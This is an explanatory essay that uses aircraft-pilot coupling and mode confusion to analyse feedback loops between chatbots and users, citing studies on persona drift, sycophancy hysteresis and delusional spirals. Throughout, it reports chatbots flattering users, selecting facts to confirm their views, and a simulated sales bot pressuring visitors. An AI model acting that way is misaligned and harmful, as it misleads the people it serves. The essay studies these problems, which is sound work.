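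Something like this happened when Qwen played a broker of inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually moved it back towards the assistant end. After enough of them, it refused half the time to help get a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

However, the 10% figure doesn't rule out persistent drift. Even if the model would quickly return to normal on its own, an intimate answer can prompt another intimate message, which keeps the drift going. The founder would not notice the difference between this and drift that persists in the model itself. These results also come from simulated users and from models that were not the most capable of their time.

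### Habits that outlast their cause

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first part of the test on real work. Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied a session at several points and asked an unrelated question in each copy, such as what the assistant's favourite programming language was. A model that denies having preferences in a new chat might answer "Python" in one of these copies. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

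Another model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The changes ranged from an improvement of 0.15 to a drop of 0.83. A simple count of features such as hedging phrases showed the same broad shift without relying on the scoring model.

The drift was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't keep growing. It usually persisted after compaction, when the software replaces a long history with a summary, though one short exchange could restore the assistant's usual manner. Text from an unrelated session changed the answers about as much as text from the real session, so the change didn't depend on what that particular user and assistant had done together. Ding and colleagues avoid claiming that a hidden "persona state" has changed.

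A model can write code in its usual way and still answer differently when someone asks about its tastes, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the steadiness that Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations. Lu and colleagues measured activations during ordinary coding replies over at most 15 turns, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after much longer sessions.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) has more useful numbers on persistence. It put series of similar questions to three models and checked whether showing a behaviour in one reply made a model more likely to show it in the next. The table shows the average chance that the next reply showed the behaviour.

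| Behaviour and question set | After a reply that showed it | After a reply that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 90% | 33% |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 89% | 30% |
| Sycophancy, user gave the correct answer | 55% | 23% |
| Sycophancy, user gave a wrong answer | 25% | 11% |
| False answers (Natural Questions) | 74% | 62% |
| False answers (TriviaQA) | 44% | 32% |

Refusal behaves most like a mode. The researchers' basic model assumes that each reply depends only on the one before it. Under that assumption, a refusal on the second question set raises the chance of another refusal by 59 percentage points at the next reply and by about 7 points five replies later. When the user gives a wrong answer, a sycophantic reply raises the chance of another by 14 points at the next reply and by about 2 points at the one after that.

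Even these measurements may overstate the carryover, because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one question about weapons would probably refuse the next without any history. The carryover shrank when they shuffled the topics. They take this as a sign that it needs a coherent conversation, but it would also shrink if the similarity between neighboring questions explained part of the measured effect.

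Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, avoids this problem by asking the same question with and without a history of pressure. For example, the user asks whether toads are frogs (they are) and insists more and more strongly that they are not. The user then asks the model to ignore that preference and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman measured how much more probability the model then gave to the wrong answer than in a conversation without the pressure. Shnaidman calls this gap sycophancy hysteresis, after the term for a changed state that persists once its cause is gone.

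On difficult questions from many subjects, the gap was 0.63 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.66 for Mistral-7B. It was 0.27 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which had only a small gap on questions about common misconceptions. Controls showed that neither the length of the conversation nor the mere mention of the wrong answer explained the gap. Habitual agreement therefore passes both parts of the test here. But all seven models tested are small, and the larger Qwen models did better on one of the two sets of questions, so the gap in a leading assistant could be much smaller.

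Deliberate role-play can also affect a model's later behavior. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), researchers told models that handle images and text to adopt one personality and then its opposite. The second instruction mostly worked, but less completely than it did without the first. A model told to be low in openness scored 2.3 on a personality questionnaire after first playing the opposite, compared with 1.0 otherwise.

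A user who asks for role-play at least knows that it has begun. Habitual agreement and drift have no such starting point and no on-screen indicator, so the user can detect them only from the wording of the replies.

### The six design features, applied to assistants

The six features that Leveson and colleagues drew from cockpits fit assistants unevenly.

| Design feature | Example in an assistant | Fit |
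|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | "Is £40 a month too much?" can ask for a judgement or for help defending the price | Good |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The same question gets a warning in one new chat and encouragement in another | Poor |
| Indirect mode change | A message about grief sends the reply to a different model | Good |
| Lack of feedback | An agent loses its persona, and the user finds out only from an odd reply | Good |
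| Limits on authority | A subscriber selects GPT-4o, but the safety router overrides the choice | Good |
| Unintended side effects | A request for an investor page makes later judgements of the business more favourable | Poor |

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) provides the example of missing feedback. An agent with a persona called Paul had lost the privileged instructions that normally tie it to the role, though the conversation still contained plenty of evidence of the persona. After an ordinary greeting, the agent treated Paul as somebody else and denied that it could communicate with the user through the chat platform Discord.

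The cockpit idea of inconsistent behaviour applies poorly to AI assistants because a language model can answer the same question differently without changing mode. An inconsistency in a cockpit points to a rule the pilot hasn't learned, but in an assistant it may be chance, so the user can't infer much from it.

Unintended side effects don't apply well to AI assistants as a design feature, because any message can influence any later reply, so the feature no longer separates risky designs from safe ones. Engineers also can't list the effects as they can for an autopilot, because a learned mode has no specification to search. Joshi and colleagues knew of 19 ways for an example flight system to enter one of its modes, and a theorem prover working from the specification helped them find two more.

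### A misread answer instead of a wrong command

In a 1999 Australian survey that Joshi and colleagues cite, 73% of 1,268 pilots had accidentally selected a wrong mode at some point. Wrong commands are probably less of a problem in chat, because people ask for what they want in ordinary words. But they can still misread the answer, as the founder did after asking the right final question. Someone who asks for ten possible names and takes the assistant's enthusiasm about the first as a recommendation makes the same kind of mistake, reading brainstorming as judgement.

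Misreading an output is probably the most common mode error with assistants. Cockpit displays with two meanings can cause the same error. An assistant's comment that a plan is "one of the stronger small-business ideas around" is similarly ambiguous, because the assistant could write it as a critic or as a co-author.

These errors are also harder to discover than a pilot's, which can show up when the aircraft moves unexpectedly. The founder may find out months later, when offices don't sign up, and even then she could blame something else, such as the weather.

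### Do users notice a change?

Complaints in September 2025 show that some subscribers noticed the safety router, and The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". But the share of users who noticed can't be inferred from complaints, because people who missed the switch had no reason to complain. Some who complained may also have blamed the router for ordinary variation in the replies.

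OpenAI tested safety summaries in ordinary chats and found no meaningful user preference between responses written with and without them. This suggests that the summaries didn't make everyday answers worse. It doesn't show whether users could tell the two kinds of response apart, because people can like two noticeably different answers equally well.

Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but that helps only users who already suspect a switch. Users who look only at what they expect to change, as the A320 pilots did, would not ask. Knowing the model's name would not have helped the founder either, since the same model could be both the critic and the co-author.

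People also carry expectations over from other systems. Hoefer's *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* describes 18 people trying a calendar that turns a spoken account of their day into entries. The calendar could handle long, rambling stories, but some participants dictated one short item at a time because they had learned to do so with Siri or Zoom's transcription. One assumed they had to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious. Some participants adjusted as they went, but most never experimented to find out what the calendar could do.

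Hoefer warns that an update can give a system entirely different "brains" behind the same "skin". He didn't change the model during the study, so his evidence on whether people notice such a change is indirect. It suggests that people may keep relying on their picture of an assistant after its mode changes. His participants could check the calendar to see whether the system had understood them, whereas the founder had only the assistant's assurance that her idea was good.

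## How does a loop between a person and a machine become unstable?

A loop becomes unstable when its gain rises above one. In an aircraft this can happen within a second or two, while instruments record what the pilot and the controls are doing. Engineers therefore understand unstable loops much better in aircraft than in conversations.

### Why "pilot-induced" was the wrong name

Engineers used to call these events "pilot-induced oscillations". *Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Problems* (1997), the opening chapter of a National Research Council report, instead uses "aircraft-pilot coupling" for unwanted motion that a pilot's corrections and an aircraft's responses produce together. The committee changed the term partly because "pilot-induced" implies that the pilot is to blame, although most severe cases come from flaws in the aircraft's design, especially in its flight control system. It also wanted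 to include motions that don't oscillate. For those that do, it kept the initials PIO but made them stand for "pilot-involved oscillations".

The pilot is part of the coupling, which occurs only when somebody is trying to control the aircraft. The aircraft would ordinarily stay stable under its flight control system alone. Investigators can often find actions that would have prevented the accident, but a pilot can rarely work them out in the seconds available. The founder is in a similar position, and the fact that her enthusiasm is part of the loop doesn't make it the cause of the instability.

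Most oscillations are harmless. Pilots tend to overcorrect until they have had some practice with an aircraft. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) mentions 15 oscillations during tests of the Saab J-35 in 1960, seven of which happened to pilots flying it for the first time.

Severe oscillations can happen even to pilots who know the aircraft well, and they require three conditions. The first is a demanding task, such as landing precisely or refuelling in the air, which makes the pilot respond strongly to small errors. Engineers call this high pilot gain. The second is an aircraft that responds in a way that makes tight control difficult, for example too slowly or too sharply. The third is a trigger that leaves the pilot using a control strategy that no longer suits the aircraft.

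### The T-38 in 1960

On 26 January 1960, a T-38 jet trainer nearly broke up in flight. It was carrying instruments, so engineers could study the event. The stability augmentation system, which moves the controls automatically to steady the aircraft, started a small, rapid pitching motion before the pilot had put any force on the stick. To stop the motion, the pilot switched off the part of the system that controlled pitch and took over.

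As the pilot tried to steady the aircraft, a new oscillation of 1.2 cycles a second developed. It reached plus and minus 5 g, or five times the acceleration of gravity, in about one cycle, then grew more slowly to plus and minus 8 g, near the limit the aircraft was built to withstand. The oscillation ended when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

All three ingredients were present. The pilot had to recover from an upset at high speed, and switching off the system had changed how the aircraft handled. The T-38 also had a bobweight, a weight in the control linkage that pushes on the stick when the aircraft accelerates, so the aircraft's motion fed back into the pilot's control.

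Letting go worked because the aircraft could steady itself and had room to do so. A pilot just above a runway may have to keep hold of the stick even though each correction makes things worse.

### How delay turns a correction into a push

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft's nose is one degree too high and the pilot corrects by 1.2 times the error at each step. If the correction acts at once, the nose ends up 0.2 degrees too low, then 0.04 too high, and the error soon disappears. If each correction acts one step late, the successive errors are 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.2, 0.5 and 1.9 degrees. The pilot follows the same rule in both cases, but the late correction arrives after the nose has already come down and pushes it down further.

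*Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples*, an appendix to a 1997 National Research Council report, compares two aircraft configurations that were almost identical except for their lag. By one standard measure, the delay was 0.054 seconds in the quicker one and 0.19 seconds in the slower one. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, test pilots rated the quicker one 2, 2 and 3, and the slower one 8, 10 and 8. The slower one also produced several oscillations.

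Delay can also appear suddenly. The control surfaces on an aircraft's wings and tail can move only so fast, so they fall behind when the pilot's commands are too large and rapid. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where the stick sends electrical signals, the pilot may not feel this lag. In the appendix's example, a pilot already near this limit makes inputs 10 to 20% larger, which is like adding 0.12 seconds of delay to an aircraft that previously had about 0.1.

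The second accident of the JAS 39, a Swedish fighter, is a severe example. During a public display in Stockholm, the pilot rolled sharply to level the wings so that he could accelerate past the crowd. The control surfaces reached the limit of their travel and then the limit of their speed. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, so he reversed the stick, which required still more movement from surfaces that were already too slow.

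The effective delay between the pilot's stick movement and the aircraft's pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800. The automatic stabilisation also depended on the control surfaces, so it stopped working effectively. The nose pitched up, and the pilot ejected 5.9 seconds into the event. Neither he nor anyone in the crowd was hurt. The event began as a rolling oscillation but ended as a single large pitch upwards, which is why the committee wanted a term that covered more than oscillations.

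### Three categories, and the one that involves modes

The National Research Council sorts oscillations into three categories according to what makes them grow.

| Category | What happens | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| I | The pilot and aircraft respond roughly in proportion, and neither changes during the event | Too much lag, or controls that are too sensitive |
| II | The control surfaces reach a limit on their speed or travel | Large, rapid commands that the surfaces can't follow |
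| III | The pilot or the aircraft changes from one way of responding to another | A change of mode, or a sudden shift in what the pilot is trying to do |

Category III matters most for adaptive assistants. It always involves at least two sets of characteristics, one before a change and one after, and a pilot who has adapted perfectly to the first may respond dangerously to the second. Smooth flying before the change provides little reassurance. A test crew found that an F-14 with slowed controls flew well only until it touched the refuelling basket.

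The crash of a YF-22, an experimental fighter, on 25 April 1992 followed this pattern. The pilot was making low passes over a runway for photographs. On the second pass he raised the landing gear while thrust vectoring, which steers the aircraft by swivelling its engine nozzles, was on. Raising the gear automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The designers hadn't intended the new setting for slow flight near the ground. The test procedures required thrust vectoring to be off at low altitude, but the test team hadn't followed them.

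Small stick movements now had much larger effects. At about 40 feet, the aircraft pitched up and down four or five times and hit the runway. The pilot escaped, but the crash destroyed the aircraft. He first thought something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. His command about the wheels had also changed how the aircraft responded to the stick, so it was an indirect mode change as well as a trigger for coupling.

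A mode error can also make the person and the automation work against each other. During an approach to Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally activated the go-around switch. The crew noticed, then engaged the autopilots, perhaps expecting them to return the aircraft to its approach path. Instead, the autopilots trimmed the nose up to climb away while the pilot pushed the control column forward to descend. By the time he disconnected them, the aircraft was badly out of trim. When he increased thrust, it pitched up to 52.6 degrees and stalled at 1,800 feet, and he couldn't recover it.

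The committee describes the problem in such takeovers as "post-transition retention of pre-transition behavior": the person keeps responding as if nothing had changed.

Knowing that the machine's behavior has changed can help a person keep the loop stable. The National Research Council's *Simulation and Analysis of the Pilot-Vehicle System* (1997) describes a demonstration in a Learjet whose controls engineers could alter. The pilot approached on a line 300 feet to one side of the runway, and at a height of about 150 feet the instructor told him to move across and land. This was easy with the normal settings. With slower controls, the aircraft seemed normal until he made the sharp correction, then began to oscillate close to the ground, and the instructor broke off the landing. On a later approach with the same slow controls, the pilot knew what to expect and avoided the oscillation by flying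 differently. This was a demonstration rather than an experiment, but it supports the idea that a person who knows about a mode change can reduce their own contribution to the loop's gain.

### How little it takes to use up a safety margin

Engineers measure how close a loop is to instability by its gain margin, the factor by which the gain could increase before disturbances stopped dying away. In demanding tasks, pilots typically leave a margin of about 1.5, which means that about two-thirds of a disturbance comes back after each trip around the loop. If the gain were 1.5 times higher, the whole disturbance would come back each time.

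Designers often make a control stick less sensitive near the centre, for fine control, and more sensitive further out. The National Research Council analyses a case in which the control slope, the extra response for each extra unit of stick input, triples beyond an input of size *a*.

If a pilot's input *A* is larger than *a*, the first part of it produces a response of *a* and the rest produces three times as much as before. The total is *a* + 3(*A* − *a*), or 3*A* − 2*a*. Dividing this by *A* gives the average gain relative to the gentle part of the stick. The loop reaches the edge of instability when that average has used up the margin:

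(3*A* − 2*a*) / *A* = 1.5

3*A* − 2*a* = 1.5*A*

*A* = 4*a*/3

The slope triples beyond *a*, but the average gain doesn't have to triple for the loop to become unstable. A pilot who already moves the stick as far as *a* needs to move it only a third further to reach the stability limit. At an input of 1.2*a* the average gain has risen by a third and the loop is still stable, while at 2*a* it has doubled and the loop is far past its limit.

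As the input grows, the average gain approaches the steeper slope but never reaches it. With a margin of 1.5, the loop therefore becomes unstable at some input size if the stick's slope increases by a factor of more than 1.5, provided that the stick can move that far. If the increase is smaller, the average gain stays within the margin and the design is safe from this particular problem.

### A minimal loop for a conversation

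Similar arithmetic can show how an unnoticed mode change might affect the founder. The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers. It tracks how far her conviction about the business exceeds what the facts support, and it has three parts:

- *r* is persistence, the share of that excess that would remain at her next turn without any encouragement.
- *k* is endorsement, how strongly the assistant supports her for a given level of conviction.
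- *h* is responsiveness, how much of the assistant's support she adds to her own conviction.

If her excess conviction is now *x*, she carries *rx* forward. The assistant answers with support worth *kx*, of which she adds *hkx*. Her conviction at the next turn is therefore:

*rx* + *hkx* = (*r* + *hk*)*x*

The loop gain is *r* + *hk*. Suppose *h* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.8, so a fifth of her excess conviction would fade each turn if she were left alone. While the assistant is a critic, *k* is 0.5, so the gain is 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 and her excess conviction slowly decays. When the assistant becomes a co-author, *k* rises to 1.0, so the gain rises to 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10 and her excess conviction doubles in about seven turns.

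If she starts with an excess of 10 points, ten turns with the critic reduce it to 6. The assistant then switches to co-author mode without her seeing it, and the stable loop becomes unstable. The next ten turns raise the excess to more than 15, and another ten raise it to about 40. The excess falls by only 5% per turn before the switch and rises by only 10% per turn after it, so she may not notice any single message where the conversation went wrong.

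If she had noticed the switch and halved her responsiveness to 0.15, the gain would have gone back to 0.95.

The earlier example of critic and co-author multiplied the two sides' responses and left out persistence. Including it makes escalation easier by lowering the threshold for *hk* from one to one-fifth, the share of the user's conviction that would otherwise fade. With these numbers, the loop becomes unstable once *k* passes two-thirds. An assistant can therefore be less enthusiastic than its user and still make her enthusiasm grow, as long as it adds more than she would lose between messages.

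The model also leaves out the assistant's influence on itself. *The Dynamics of Delusion* fitted a more complicated loop to the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. On average, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest of the loop's four paths. This influence could also accumulate, because a new delusional message often arrived before the effect of the last one had faded. The result supports adding this path to the model, but the study's numbers shouldn't be used there, because the 19 people had severe experiences and chose to donate their logs, and the statistics can't establish causation.

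Suppose that half of the assistant's previous endorsement carries over into its next reply, on top of what it would otherwise give. Even the critic, with *k* at 0.5, then makes the founder's excess conviction eventually grow by about 8% a turn. If *s* is the share that carries over, the loop is stable only when *hk* is less than (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). Here *hk* is 0.15, above the limit of 0.10. Testing the assistant's replies one at a time, without its own earlier praise in the transcript, would miss this instability.

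### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

In the feedback model described by the National Research Council, a pilot correcting the aircraft's pitch compares the nose's actual angle with the desired one and moves the stick to reduce the difference. These models work best for tasks such as landing, which leave a trained pilot little choice about what to do. Unlike the pilot, the founder has no display showing how confident she ought to be, and she may not think of her confidence as something to control.

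The two kinds of loop also tend to fail differently. The T-38's pilot was trying to reduce the motion, and his corrections sent it first one way and then the other. The founder and her assistant strengthen each other's approval instead of correcting it, so her conviction should move steadily in one direction, like the microphone's howl building up. She also gets less warning than the pilot, who can tell from violent pitching that something is wrong, because an assistant that increasingly agrees with her may seem to be working better.

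Conversations that do have a target can overshoot it. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models to write stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model received a message saying whether the story was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and actual scores. Despite this feedback, the models' scores often overshot the target over five turns instead of settling on it.

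Without examples, none of the three models could reliably reach the full range of requested levels. With five examples, two of them could do so by the fifth turn, although the overshoots were more visible. Larger models did better, but a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, tested without examples, still missed the target by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random scores. The models were much weaker than today's leading assistants, so the experiment shows that this kind of overshoot can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

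The minimal loop is least realistic after the first few doublings, because it lets conviction grow forever, while a real person can't become more than certain. People also don't add a fixed share of every compliment to their confidence, so *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models users who weigh evidence by the rules of probability.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* describes a feedback loop that levels off. The loop's gain is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The user's own tendency to switch back and forth between two views counteracts this feedback. When the user has no initial preference, belief moves away from neutral once the gain exceeds twice the switching rate. It then grows towards one of two extremes until the switching pulls it back strongly enough to stop the growth. With a switching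 rate of 0.5 and a gain of 2, the user settles at a belief of about 90% in one view or the other.

A slight lean at the start can decide which of the two views wins, so the same loop can strengthen a true belief or a false one. The model isn't based on user data, but it shows that a loop can level off without returning to normal. *Drift No More?* (2025) also treats drift over many turns as a bounded process, with forces that pull it towards stable points. Some stable points are unsafe. For example, a founder who stays 90% sure of a bad plan is stable in the engineering sense.

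### Attempts to control a conversation

Researchers have begun to apply control theory to language models more directly, but *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) finds the field fragmented and without a unified framework. Some of the new work concerns models that help run physical machines. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) names the lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem there.

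Two studies from 2026 examine parts of the loop that the founder's example leaves out. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* simulates a model that makes a report and people who repeat it back without adding any evidence. Their trust in the next round is 60% of their present trust plus 40% of the model's confidence, and greater trust can lead to more repetitions. Making the models less sensitive to inherited reports reduced drift and two measures of error by 65% to 91% on average. The simulated people followed a formula, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real users, but the mechanism probably does. An assistant that counts its own claims as new evidence when a user repeats them will become more confident for no good reason.

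*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of language-model agents that share beliefs while a checker corrects them. It proves that, much as with the late pitch correction, too strong a correction makes the beliefs unstable even when it arrives only one step late. Chat replies usually come quickly, so this kind of delay probably matters more in the training loop, where a developer's correction may reach users weeks after they complained.

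In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) put a controller into a simulated sales conversation. One language model played a chatbot on a financial company's website, and another played visitors with different personalities. The visitor scored its own resistance to speaking to an adviser. To try to lower it, they used a PID controller, a standard device that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Other software chose the sales approach.

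Across more than 60,000 simulations, the full system got 78.1% of visitors to contact an adviser with low resistance, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot that had only written instructions. But the controller also limited the scores the simulated visitor could give its own resistance. When resistance was falling, for example, the next score couldn't be higher than the last. These limits therefore produced part of the measured success, and no designer can impose them on a real customer's feelings. Liss and colleagues acknowledge that a human visitor provides no such score, and that inferring one from ordinary language would be much harder.

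The controlled chatbot also did worse than the plain one with one of the six visitor types, bereaved people. It got 65.6% of them to contact an adviser, compared with 90.1% for the plain chatbot. Liss and colleagues blame the structured sales approach, which tried to persuade these visitors when empathy would have been enough.

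## Could an agreeable chatbot lead even a careful reasoner into a false belief?

In mathematical models, a user who reasons perfectly can become almost certain of something false if she takes an agreeable chatbot to be impartial. If she suspects that it flatters her, this happens far less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot.

### The theory of mutual reinforcement

Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop between chatbots and their users in *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and training on people's ratings makes chatbots tend to supply it. When a chatbot validates a suspicion in fluent, confident prose, the user mistakes this for an independent opinion and becomes more certain, which keeps the loop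 going.

Dohnány and colleagues expect people with mental health conditions to be at greatest risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with social anxiety may replace human company with a chatbot and lose chances to test their ideas on others.

Dohnány and colleagues had little evidence for their theory when it appeared. In their simulation of paranoid users, they also gave the chatbot different personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The result shows that a loop can form once a chatbot has such a tendency, but not that an ordinary chatbot would develop that tendency. They call many parts of their proposal speculative and don't know how common the problem is.

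*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name. In the classic condition, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone who doesn't have the illness, but a chatbot isn't ill, and the user may be. Dohnány and colleagues claim only a resemblance, and they use a chatbot's "belief" as shorthand for its ability to play a character who has beliefs. The objection therefore weakens the psychiatric comparison more than it weakens the case for a feedback loop.

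The theory also treats several chatbot habits as one. *Characterizing the spiral* distinguishes copying the user's way of speaking, elaborating on the user's ideas, and validating those ideas without challenge. Only the last is sycophancy. A chatbot that invents new details for a user's conspiracy theory is elaborating on it, not just agreeing with it.

### One round of conversation, step by step

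The verbal theory leaves open whether a user has to reason badly to be led into a false belief. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues test this by simulating a user who has no preference for comfortable conclusions. She is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

Suppose that the founder wants to know whether enough offices will pay for her bicycle repairs. She starts undecided, at 50%, and the truth is that they won't. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

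1. The founder voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that offices will pay, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately samples two facts. Each is a weak clue that points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot chooses what to report. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true. The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic.
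4. The founder updates her belief. If she trusts the bot, she treats every claim as a fact it chose impartially.

A claim that favours the business has probability 3/5 if offices will pay and 2/5 if they won't, so each favourable claim multiplies the founder's odds by the ratio of the two, 1.5. One takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. An unfavourable claim divides the odds by 1.5, so her belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. Twelve more favourable claims than unfavourable ones give odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which makes her 99.2% sure. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer.

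The feedback comes from the founder's choice of opinion. Let *p* be her belief that offices will pay and *s* the sycophancy rate. If the bot can invent facts, the chance that its next claim favours the business is:

*sp* + 0.4(1 − *s*)

With a sycophancy rate of 80%, the chance that she gets support for her belief rises with her confidence, from 48% when she is undecided to 80% when she is 90% sure.

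Setting this expression equal to one half gives a tipping point of *p* = 0.4 + 0.1/*s*. If her belief is above this point, the next claim will probably push her further from the truth. The tipping point is a belief of 52.5% at a sycophancy rate of 80%, and 60% at a rate of 50%. If the rate is below one-sixth, the tipping point is above 100%, so the claims favour the truth on average whatever she believes, although she could still get misleading ones by chance.

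### Trusting and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 points. They paired two kinds of user with two kinds of bot. The table shows how the share of catastrophic spirals changed.

| User | Bot that may invent facts | Bot that only selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Significant rise already at 10% sycophancy; reaches one half at 100% | Lower, but still a significant rise at 10% |
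| Forewarned | Much lower; significantly raised from 10% to 50% sycophancy, and declines from 60% | Significantly raised from 20% upwards; misleads this user more than the inventing bot does |

An impartial bot almost never misleads the trusting user, because the chance of misleading facts ever getting twelve ahead of accurate ones is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. At full sycophancy, the reports of the bot that invents facts don't depend on the truth, so the conversation drifts towards whichever answer the user happened to favour early on, which is wrong half the time.

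A bot restricted to true facts can't always find one that supports the user's view. When the founder voices the false view, at least one of the bot's two facts will support her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a randomly chosen fact. At full sycophancy, the restriction raises the tipping point from 50% to about 71%. Fewer users reach it, but those who do can become certain of something false without ever reading a false statement.

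The forewarned user begins by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then learns about the offices and the bot at the same time. If the bot nearly always agrees with her, she soon notices and ignores it, and her belief stays near 50%. A moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous because some of its replies are informative. Selected truths are also harder to detect, since the bot still reports an unwelcome fact when both facts are unwelcome. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why selected truths mislead the forewarned user more than inventions do.

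The effect on her is small, however, and the rules of probability limit it. A perfect reasoner with an accurate picture of the bot will be wrong in only about one in a hundred of the cases where she reaches 99% certainty. She can therefore become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small but argue that even a very small increase is dangerous at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

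*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds instead of 100. When the bot could invent facts, trusting users became deluded in 44.5% of conversations at 80% sycophancy and in 50.6% at full sycophancy. The rate for forewarned users stayed below 0.2% throughout. Konigsberg ran at most 1,500 conversations for each forewarned setting, so the simulation could easily have missed a small rise in that rate. Still, the results confirm that the warning removes most of the danger in this model.

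A careful reasoner is in serious danger mainly when she is wrong about her source. The trusting user reasons perfectly, but she assumes that the bot chooses its claims impartially when it actually favors claims that agree with her. This mistake is a kind of mode confusion.

Konigsberg adds that a forewarned user may protect herself without protecting others. In this version, the user talks to the bot and then spends ten rounds talking with a friend who trusts her. When the bot was fully sycophantic, the friend's average belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than when the bot was impartial. If the user was forewarned, the gap was 9.8 points, which Konigsberg interprets as hidden bias. But average belief doesn't distinguish a friend who was misled from one who learned less. A forewarned user who has learned to ignore the bot stays near 50% and has learned little about the truth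 that she could pass on, so the friend's average is lower even if nobody believes a falsehood.

### A bot that errs at random

A chatbot's fabricated claims might mislead people simply because they are false, even without feedback. To test this, Chandra and colleagues replaced the sycophantic replies with random ones, which supported either answer with equal probability regardless of the view the user had just expressed.

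At an 80% rate, the random bot and the sycophantic bot each have a 48% chance of supporting the false answer with their next claim when the user is undecided. When she becomes 90% sure of the false answer, the sycophantic bot's chance rises to 80% while the random bot's stays at 48%, because the only difference between them is that the sycophantic bot responds to her belief.

Random errors also produced some catastrophic spirals, because the trusting user overestimated the bot's reliability. Sycophancy produced significantly more of them at every rate above zero. This is good evidence that, within the model, the feedback does harm beyond what the false claims do on their own.

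For forewarned users, the comparison reverses at rates of 80% and above. They can detect flattery because it follows their opinions, a pattern that random errors lack.

### Two stable states and a sudden way back

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, June 2026) models how a user's belief can settle near either of two extremes, one false and one true. The belief moves like a ball on a landscape with a valley near each extreme. The paper also shows what it takes to move the belief out of the false valley.

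The model measures belief by *x*, the natural logarithm of the odds on the false view. It is zero at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. If the user leans equally towards both views to begin with, *x* changes at the rate:

*ax* − 2*r* sinh *x* − *e*

Here *a* is the feedback gain, *r* is the rate at which she would switch between the two views on her own, and *e* is the strength of outside evidence for the truth. Her belief levels off short of certainty because sinh *x* is almost equal to *x* near zero but grows much faster away from zero.

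With the same values as before (*r* at 0.5 and *a* at 2), the false valley lies at a belief of about 90%. Suppose her belief is there and a friend begins to supply evidence. At a strength of 0.8, the evidence lowers her belief only to 84%, and at 0.9 only to 80%. At 0.91 the false valley no longer exists, and her belief falls to 8%.

The friend's first efforts may therefore bring her close to the edge and still seem useless. If the friend gives up at 0.9, her belief drifts back to 90%, but if she has already crossed into the other valley, she stays there when the evidence stops. This is hysteresis, and here it helps her. Strong misleading evidence can push somebody out of a true belief just as suddenly.

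A bot that selects which true facts to present makes it harder for a user to recover from a false belief. Its selection depends on what the user already believes, so it strengthens the feedback instead of opposing it, and this effect grows as the user trusts its sources more. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sources for bias, even when each fact is accurate.

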